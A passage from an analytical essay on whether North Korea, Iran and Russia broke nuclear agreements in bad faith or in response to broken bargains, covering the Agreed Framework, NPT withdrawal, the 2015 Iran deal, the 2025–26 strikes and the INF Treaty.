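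| Move towards normal political and economic relations | Both | Washington had eased some sanctions; neither side had opened a liaison office |

The freeze kept North Korea from obtaining a great deal of plutonium. The working reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, roughly one bomb's worth, so eight years of freeze prevented at most about 50 kilograms. The rods in storage held another 25 to 30. The two unfinished reactors could have made far more. If output scaled with electrical capacity, the 50-megawatt plant would have made some 60 kilograms a year and the 200-megawatt plant some 240, enough together for dozens of bombs annually. This is an upper estimate, because North Korea might never have finished, fueled and run them. But both deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed either, so the limit on plutonium from these two reactors outlasted the agreement.

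The reactor project was years late, and North Korea was holding up the inspections required for its completion. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check the country's original declaration. KEDO expected to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. To keep that date, inspectors had to begin work between mid-2001 and mid-2002, but North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work. It argued in effect that it should not let inspectors examine its past nuclear activities while the reactors were still mostly unbuilt. Each side had some grounds for blaming the other for the delay.

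### Enrichment: bad faith or a hedge?

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted, during talks with Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly, that their country had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea denied admitting this and said it had told Kelly only that it was entitled to have nuclear weapons.

The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but that is a weak defence of North Korea. Its 1992 accord with South Korea prohibited all enrichment plants, and a secret weapons programme would have violated the NPT whatever material it used.

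The starting date is better evidence of motive, but it remains uncertain. American intelligence told Congress in November 2002 that the centrifuge effort had begun about two years earlier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a nuclear smuggling network, had probably been helping North Korea since the late 1990s. The main construction phase of the first light-water reactor began only in February 2000, so it was clear by then that the reactor could not be ready in 2003. A centrifuge programme that started that year could well have been a hedge against American default. If North Korea was already seeking centrifuges in the mid-1990s, before the delays were serious, bad faith is the more likely explanation.

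The scale of the programme was also in doubt for years. In 2007 a senior American intelligence official expressed only moderate confidence that it was continuing. North Korea removed the doubt in November 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

Koch and colleagues count North Korean breaches of six sets of commitments between 1992 and 2009, and they fault Washington for moving from threats to inducements after it signed the Agreed Framework. Their case is strongest for the period before 1994. North Korea filed its false declaration when it had little to complain about, months after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from the South and cancelled that year's Team Spirit exercise. The broken-bargain reading fits the years of the freeze better, because a government interested only in cheating would hardly have left its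 one proven source of bomb material idle for eight years.

My reading of the enrichment evidence would be too strong if it treated a hedge as innocent, however.

 Because North Korea hid the programme, its discovery was almost certain to wreck the bargain that it might have been meant to insure.

Washington's response also had a downside. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November 2002 over an enrichment programme that was probably years from producing a bomb. On 12 December North Korea cited the suspension and announced the end of the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. It then restarted the reactor and said it had extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, which gave it the material for its first weapons.

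### Leaving with one day's notice

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The party itself judges whether the events are serious enough. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the Security Council, and the notice must state what the events are. The notice period gives everyone else a chance to respond.

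On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It reasoned that it had to give only one more day of notice, because it had given notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

The argument rested on a decade-old disagreement about whether North Korea was still a member of the treaty. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time that Western lawyers considered it a member because it had suspended its withdrawal, while Pyongyang held that it had left and had suspended the effect of leaving only so that it could talk to the United States. In a statement circulated at the United Nations in 1994, North Korea claimed a "unique NPT status" and argued that Washington had accepted this by negotiating over limited inspections. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement remained fully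 in force, and refused to let the scope of inspections depend on progress in those talks.

Critics of the 2003 withdrawal argue that Article X contains no procedure for suspending a notice, and that letting a state revive one years later, with one day left to run, defeats the purpose of the waiting period. They also note that North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party. In North Korea's favour, the treaty does not forbid suspension, and the United States had agreed to the June 1993 joint statement that announced the suspension.

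Even if North Korea miscounted the notice period, a fresh notice given on 10 January 2003 would have expired on 10 April. The Security Council met on 9 April and expressed "concern". To argue that North Korea remained a member after 10 April, one has to show that the notice itself was invalid or that a state cannot leave while in breach. Neither the parties as a whole nor the governments that keep the treaty's official documents (Russia, Britain and the United States) have ever issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea is still a member. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman avoided a ruling by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself.

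The ambiguity over North Korea's status suits the treaty's other parties. Accepting the withdrawal would concede that a state caught cheating can free itself of its obligations, while rejecting it would leave them with a nuclear-armed member they cannot bring into compliance. The practical result for inspectors was the same either way. North Korea's safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership, so Pyongyang no longer recognised any duty to admit them, and it kept everything it had built.

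### The Six-Party Talks

From August 2003, China hosted talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes and return to the NPT in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. The six governments left the order of these steps vague, and the next day North Korea said it expected a light-water reactor before it disarmed.

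That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. American officials described this as law enforcement, but North Korea saw it as a breach of the new agreement and boycotted the talks. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Within a week the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the treaty, wording that supports either view of the country's legal status under the treaty.

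Four months after the test, the six governments agreed that North Korea would shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, and Washington arranged the release of the Macau money. IAEA inspectors confirmed in July 2007 that five facilities had closed. The agency had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since the end of 2002, according to its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007).

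The talks broke down over the same issue as in 1992. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of reactor records, and American officials said they found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. Washington wanted a written agreement that inspectors could take samples, but North Korea would not put that in writing, and the last round of talks ended that December without a deal. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left on 16 April and have not been back. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test in May.

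### The bargains of 2012 and 2018–19

Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in December 2011. On 29 February 2012, North Korea agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and to readmit inspectors. The United States offered 240,000 tonnes of food aid. The two governments published separate statements instead of one agreed text. Within weeks, Pyongyang announced that it would launch a satellite. American negotiators said they had warned that a satellite launch would break the deal, since space rockets and long-range missiles use much the same technology. The North Koreans replied that a satellite was not a missile. They launched in April, the rocket failed, and Washington cancelled the food aid.

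This episode is hard to blame on an American breach, because the United States had barely had time to deliver anything. Ambiguous wording, which the Chayeses thought responsible for many breaches, may have been the cause, although North Korea knew how Washington would interpret a launch.

Kim was in a much stronger position when he next negotiated, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test in September 2017 and its first flights of missiles able to reach the United States. He met President Trump in Singapore on 12 June 2018, and they issued a joint statement covering security guarantees and a commitment to work towards denuclearisation (Cole, 2026, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*). North Korea paused its tests and Trump suspended major exercises with South Korea, but neither leader had defined denuclearisation.

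At his second summit with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Security Council's main economic sanctions were lifted. Trump wanted more, including enrichment sites elsewhere that North Korea had not acknowledged, and the talks collapsed. Without an inspected declaration, Washington could not tell how much of the programme a deal would eliminate, while Kim had no reason to list his remaining sites for a government that had threatened to attack him in 2017. The two leaders met again briefly that June, at the border between the two Koreas, but did not resolve the dispute.

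### The programme at the end of 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more, according to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin. Production capacity has grown since. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The agency saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been enriching uranium since January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that workers had finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant by late October, and lists another suspected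 site at Kusong. Al Momento's *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear* (2026) reported in November that the old plutonium reactor was still running.

After losing access to North Korea's facilities in 2009, the IAEA had to identify the new plant by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim. Outsiders can still detect a large building, and sometimes the heat or traffic around it, but what they know about the inside depends heavily on what Pyongyang chooses to show. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA acknowledged in 2022 that without access it could not confirm what was happening at the facilities.

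North Korea now rejects the premise of the earlier bargains. In March 2026 Kim Jong Un called its nuclear status "irreversible" and ruled out trading disarmament for economic benefits, according to Emirates 24/7's *Kim Jong Un* (2026). In May its ambassador to the United Nations said the country was "not bound by the NPT in any case", according to Gokmen's *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation* (2026). He insisted that North Korea had left in accordance with Article X and told the United States to examine its own record of abandoning agreements, according to the Libyan news site Ean Libya. The IAEA's member states replied in September with a resolution stating that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, accused the agency of double standards, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows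 to maintain nuclear force* (2026).

Washington has considered offering North Korea more while asking for less in return. Before Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026, American officials discussed a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea's arsenal nor require its complete elimination. In exchange, they would have asked for limits on nuclear and missile tests. Super Express' *Trump wyciągnął rękę do Kim Dzong Una. Nie osiągnięto porozumienia*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Kim pressed for recognition as a nuclear state and that the Americans did not accept his terms. Yet days before a state visit to Beijing at the start of December, Kim said publicly that North Korea would "never seek the recognition and approval of anyone", as quoted by Feng (2026) in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for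 failure*.

Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean specialist on the North, thinks Kim probably concluded after Hanoi that the United States was untrustworthy under either party, according to The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026). That would support the broken-bargain reading, but Kim also needs a bargain less than his father did. Russia now gives him economic and military support in return for help in its war against Ukraine. China's president made no public mention of denuclearisation in three meetings with Kim over about 15 months.

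## Iran: did compliance last as long as the bargain did?

Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for nearly fourteen months after the United States left it. Its record under the NPT is much worse. It hid nuclear work from inspectors for about eighteen years before 2003, and it has never fully explained some of that work.

### What Iran had hidden

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium. The IAEA's director general asked to see the sites, and in February 2003 Iran showed him Natanz. Iran was preparing to enrich uranium there in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges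 was nearly complete, and a larger hall was meant to hold more than 50,000.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran was still under an old rule that required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. Heavy-water plants were not covered by safeguards. The clear violations involved small amounts of material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) found that Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had then processed some of it at undeclared locations.

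Inspectors noticed that 1.9 kilograms of the imported uranium gas was missing. Iran first blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted that technicians had used the gas to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran, where it had denied using nuclear material. In a second report, in November, the IAEA described a centrifuge programme going back 18 years and a "policy of concealment" that had lasted until October. The agency had no evidence at that stage that the hidden work was part of a weapons programme.

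Iran has argued that it had to work quietly because Washington pressed foreign suppliers to drop their contracts. This argument has some merit, since in 1997 China abandoned a deal to build a uranium conversion plant. But American pressure doesn't explain why Iran failed to report uranium it already had.

Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed it in early 2006, as the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. UN sanctions followed. In 2009 Western leaders revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. Although Iran had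 not answered every question, the board then closed the inquiry so that the new deal could take effect.

### How the 2015 deal worked

The limits in the table come from the text of the deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the European Union). They were chosen mainly to lengthen Iran's breakout time.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | For how long |
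|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Natanz | No more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges | 10 years |
| Fordow | 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges kept in place, with no uranium | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | A new design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium; spent fuel sent abroad | Life of the reactor |
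| Centrifuge parts | IAEA surveillance of rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring at every plant that produces it | 25 years |

A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, if one counts a bomb as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and leaves 0.3 per cent of that isotope in the waste. The permitted stockpile already embodied about 900 units of that work. An IR-1 performs about 0.9 units a year, so the time needed at Natanz was

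(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year.

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of enriched uranium, and American officials put its breakout time at two to three months. Increasing the stockpile, the enrichment level or the number of centrifuges would shorten breakout time, so the deal had to limit all three.

The monitoring covered the whole chain from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. Inspectors had a long-term presence in Iran and used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. To cheat, Iran would have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a secret plant.

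A separate procedure covered suspicious places that Iran had not declared. If Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. The two sides had 14 days to settle the matter, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*. If they could not, it went to the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight participants. Under *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the commission had to meet within three days of a request on such a question. It had seven days in all to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that Iran could clear out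 a small laboratory in 24 days. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove, but a workshop testing explosives or electronics might well have escaped detection.

Iran would get relief from sanctions on its oil, banks, shipping and trade once the IAEA confirmed that it had taken the first steps. The Europeans and the Security Council promised to terminate their nuclear sanctions, but the United States promised only to "cease the application" of its own and to seek changes in the law up to eight years later. Until then, the president kept the sanctions suspended by signing waivers every few months, and a successor could stop signing them.

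Snapback protected the other participants if Iran defaulted. Any of them could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief in place. Russia could ordinarily have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback the United States, Britain or France could bring back the old ones by vetoing that resolution.

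Iran had no comparable remedy against the United States. It could complain to the Joint Commission, but no vote there could force American banks or the US Treasury to act. But the text recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and Iran relied on this passage after 2018.

### Compliance before and after the American exit

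The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps. Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and the core of the Arak reactor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group that supports arms control. In its quarterly reports over the next two years, the IAEA found Iran within the limits on enrichment and its uranium stockpile. Iran twice exceeded a 130-tonne limit on heavy water in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and shipped the excess abroad.

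Verification was weaker on weapons design. One section of the deal banned activities such as computer modelling of a nuclear explosion, but in 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency had limited tools for checking compliance with that section. Russia disputed that the agency had any role in checking it. The finding of compliance was therefore very strong for uranium but much weaker for research that used no uranium.

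President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. His main complaints were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million by the summer of 2019. European governments set up a payment channel called INSTEX to preserve some trade, but it did not complete its first transaction until March 2020.

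Iran stayed within the uranium limits throughout this period. On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement and days after the United States ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, Iran gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil and banking benefits. It then began to exceed the limits.

| Date | What Iran did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed the 300 kg stockpile limit and enriched to about 4.5 per cent | US oil exemptions had ended; Europe had not restored trade |
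| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | A second 60-day deadline had passed |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | A third deadline had passed |
| January 2020 | Renounced the remaining limit on centrifuge numbers | The US had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent at Fordow | Parliament had ordered it after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
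| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring | The same law had set a deadline for lifting sanctions |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent | An explosion had damaged Natanz; Iran blamed Israel |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 surveillance cameras | The IAEA's board had criticised it for not explaining uranium traces |

The change of February 2021 did more lasting damage to verification than any earlier one. Inspectors could still measure uranium at declared plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but they could no longer count centrifuges as workshops made them or visit undeclared places at short notice. Iran agreed to keep recordings from some of the cameras and hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions, but it never handed them over. By 2023 the IAEA said it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had built in the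 meantime, so a full return to the deal would no longer have restored what inspectors knew in 2018.

### Bargaining, or building towards a bomb?

The order of events fits the broken-bargain reading well. Iran started with steps it could reverse in weeks, announced each one in advance, and let inspectors measure the results. It also repeatedly said it would return to the limits if sanctions relief was restored. A government rushing to build a bomb would have been very unlikely to wait fourteen months and then start by enriching to only 4.5 per cent.

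Sceptics reply that an opportunist would have behaved the same way between 2016 and 2018. Iran received its relief early and the main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, so it had little to lose by waiting. This is a good argument against treating two years of compliance as proof of goodwill, but it accounts less well for how much Iran gave up. Iran parted with nearly all of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges, which made the deal deep in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues.

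Enrichment to 60 per cent is harder to explain as bargaining alone. Iran had no reactor that needed fuel at that level, and its production sped up when talks were going badly. Its stock of 60 per cent uranium grew from about 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, so Iran added more than half of the later total in under eight months. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in *The Jewish Press*, argues that Iran "did not simply wait for diplomacy" after 2018 and that the stockpile itself brought on the air strikes. But American intelligence agencies assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and three months later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The stockpile gave Iran something to trade and also brought it closer to a bomb,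 so Iran may not have had to choose between the two.

The talks of 2021 and 2022 were the best chance to test whether restoring the benefits would restore compliance. President Biden offered to return to the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, which Biden could not give, since even a treaty would not have ruled out withdrawal. Iran also wanted the IAEA to end its inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The demand for a guarantee followed from the earlier American withdrawal, but the demand to end the inquiry is what one would expect of a government with something to hide.

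The IAEA's inquiry into Iran's undeclared nuclear work is the best evidence of bad faith after 2015. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's past weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran, so Iran had kept the documents while it was complying with the deal. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a site that Iran had never declared. Iran later refused them access to two other locations for months. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it did not accuse Iran of still running such a programme.

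The evidence suggests that Iran's compliance with measurable limits depended on what it received in return, but that its concealment of past nuclear work did not, since it hid that work before sanctions, under sanctions and during sanctions relief. Inspectors could rely on the 2017 uranium count without believing what Iran said about its work in 1999.

### The strikes of 2025 and the return of sanctions

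On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations for failing to explain the uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman for a sixth round of talks. American aircraft joined on 22 June and hit the three main enrichment and conversion sites, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

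The attacks ended inspection at the most important sites, which no diplomatic dispute had done. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June under a law passed by parliament, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and the danger to Iranian facilities (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities later that year, but not to the bombed ones.

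Britain, France and Germany had until 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted, to use snapback. They offered to extend this deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, and on 28 August they began the 30-day process for restoring sanctions. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans judged that this did not meet their conditions. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions relief received only four of the Security Council's fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay by six months also received only four votes a week later, and the old sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

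Iran, Russia and China called the European snapback invalid, arguing that the Europeans had not honoured their own economic promises after 2018 and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. The United States had tried snapback in August 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. The European claim was much stronger, since all three governments had remained participants and Iran was clearly over the limits. Still, the penalty fell on Iran, which had broken the limits only after the United States left, while the United States was never at risk of a penalty for leaving. Within two months Iran had declared the Cairo arrangement void.

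A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. Within a month the attackers had struck Natanz again and fired projectiles at the area around the Bushehr nuclear power plant at least three times, according to *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* in the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian state. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Instead, the fighting resumed. American aircraft struck a missile site on an Iranian island as late as 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

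On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The legal ground was still the old uranium traces, not the bombed sites. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China would block any action. The Council also had little left to threaten, since snapback had restored its sanctions a year earlier.

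### The missing 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began in June 2025. That is enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency's yardstick is the "significant quantity", the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The calculation is

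440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6.

The result is a slight overestimate, because further enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. If Iran enriched the stock to 90 per cent and left the waste at 20 per cent, it would have enough for about nine weapons. But a skilled designer might need less than 25 kilograms per weapon.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, by the same standard formulas that give a one-year breakout time. A small hall of centrifuges could do the rest in weeks. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon, which would take longer.

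Nobody outside Iran can say where all of this uranium is. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remains at one site, according to *The Straits Times*, and that alone would be nearly enough for five weapons. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", but said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but learned nothing there about the stockpile.

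Inspectors also have to find an enrichment plant. Shortly before the June 2025 war, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new one at Isfahan. The agency has never inspected it and "does not know" its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The problem is similar to the one in 2002. In February 2003, Iran agreed to describe any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but it stopped applying that rule in 2007 and again in 2021. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot drop the rule on its own.

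The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and Iran probably cannot enrich uranium at anything like its former rate. But outsiders now know much less about its stockpile of enriched uranium. In early June 2025 the IAEA could report the stockpile's size to a tenth of a kilogram, but eighteen months later it could not say how much had survived.

### Did inspectors help the bombers?

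Iran now cites security as its main reason for keeping inspectors out. Its mission in Vienna said on 18 November that an attacker could use the information inspectors gather, according to The Jewish Press editorial. Tehran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive details about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

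Grossi has dismissed the idea that an IAEA report caused the June 2025 war, and has said the report contained little that was new. The agency's rules require it to keep what inspectors learn confidential, and the 2015 deal repeated that requirement. On the first day of the Israeli attack, Grossi said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but neither he nor the IAEA's board condemned Israel or the United States by name. Iran can point to a precedent for doing so, since the board and the Security Council both condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

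No public evidence shows that inspectors gave the attackers targets. The attackers had little need for such help, because Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and commercial satellites photograph both. Israel also had its own sources inside Iran, who helped it steal the nuclear archive in 2018 and kill nuclear scientists in their homes in 2025. Iran still has some reason to fear that inspections can serve as cover for spying, because American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop in the 1990s, as American officials told newspapers in 1999.

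The Iranian complaint is harder to answer in a weaker form, that inspectors' findings can contribute to a decision to attack even if inspectors leak nothing. The IAEA's published reports showed every government how much 60 per cent uranium Iran had, and Israel cited the size of the stockpile when it went to war. Israel struck while inspectors were in the country measuring that stockpile, which counts against the Jewish Press's view that "Transparency is the surest protection against attack". Iran was probably safer in 2017 because it had little enriched uranium as well as many inspectors, and inspection alone did not protect it once the stockpile had grown.

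At the board's November meeting, the four Western governments that proposed the referral accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran may well be using the danger as an excuse. It had incentives to keep the fate of the uranium uncertain, since nobody can bomb or bargain away material they cannot find. But the danger is also real. Sky News Arabia reported that in late November President Trump said that if the United States took any further step, it would "certainly" hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, even though Washington had seen no real activity there. Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps to bring inspectors back, but neither side has offered the assurance that would make those steps possible.

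Indirect talks have covered the uranium since at least early November, according to Trump. Later that month, Araghchi said Iran could accept an arrangement for the stock as long as it stayed in the country and met Iran's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Both conditions conflict with Washington's. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to sell its excess uranium abroad or dilute it, and shipped most of it to Russia. By 29 November Araghchi reported no new developments, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, and Iran's proposal at that point offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the American naval blockade and sanctions.

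### The debate on leaving the NPT

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but politicians at the centre of its government now discuss leaving, which used to be a fringe idea. In late March 2026 members of parliament introduced an urgent bill that would declare Iran's exit, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal, and endorse nuclear cooperation with friendly states, such as BRICS members. According to Newsmax (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesman asked what Iran gained from a treaty whose stronger members attacked Iranian facilities, but added that Tehran would respect the treaty as long as Iran remained a party.

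The September referral strengthened the campaign. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the signatories argue that the treaty balances non-proliferation against its members' rights and security, and that it has failed to deliver the latter. They say Iran accepted "maximum supervision", which brought it no security and became a tool for finding targets. They invoke Article X, the withdrawal clause North Korea used in 2003, and describe the attacks as the extraordinary events it requires.

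They are half right about the text of the treaty. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but the NPT does not prohibit members from attacking a state's nuclear plants, so the strikes did not violate it, whether or not they violated the UN Charter. Iran has a stronger case for withdrawing under Article X, since repeated bombing of safeguarded facilities is a more obvious reason to leave than any North Korea gave in 1993.

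On 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider the proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal and revise the country's defence doctrine, La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly, but only once the state's leadership had made the decision, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran's leaders had announced no decision by the start of December.

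They have reasons to hesitate. Russia, which votes in Iran's favor in Vienna and New York, does not want it to leave, according to Kommersant. Formal notice would also start a three-month waiting period, during which the United States and Israel might well attack again. Iran already withholds most of what membership requires it to show, so leaving would let it hide little more. As long as Tehran only threatens to leave, it has one more thing to trade. If it did leave, its safeguards agreement would end, and the IAEA would lose its legal claim to look for the 440.9 kilograms.

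## Russia and the INF Treaty: can a hidden violation be proved and repaired?

Russia hid its banned missile, whereas Iran exceeded its limits openly while inspectors measured the results. By American estimates, Russia began developing the missile only after inspections under the INF Treaty had ended. The treaty's first thirteen years had gone much better.

### What the inspections achieved

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each and could reach most NATO countries. Each American missile carried one, so Moscow gave up far more than Washington did. Over thirteen years the United States conducted 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states conducted 540.

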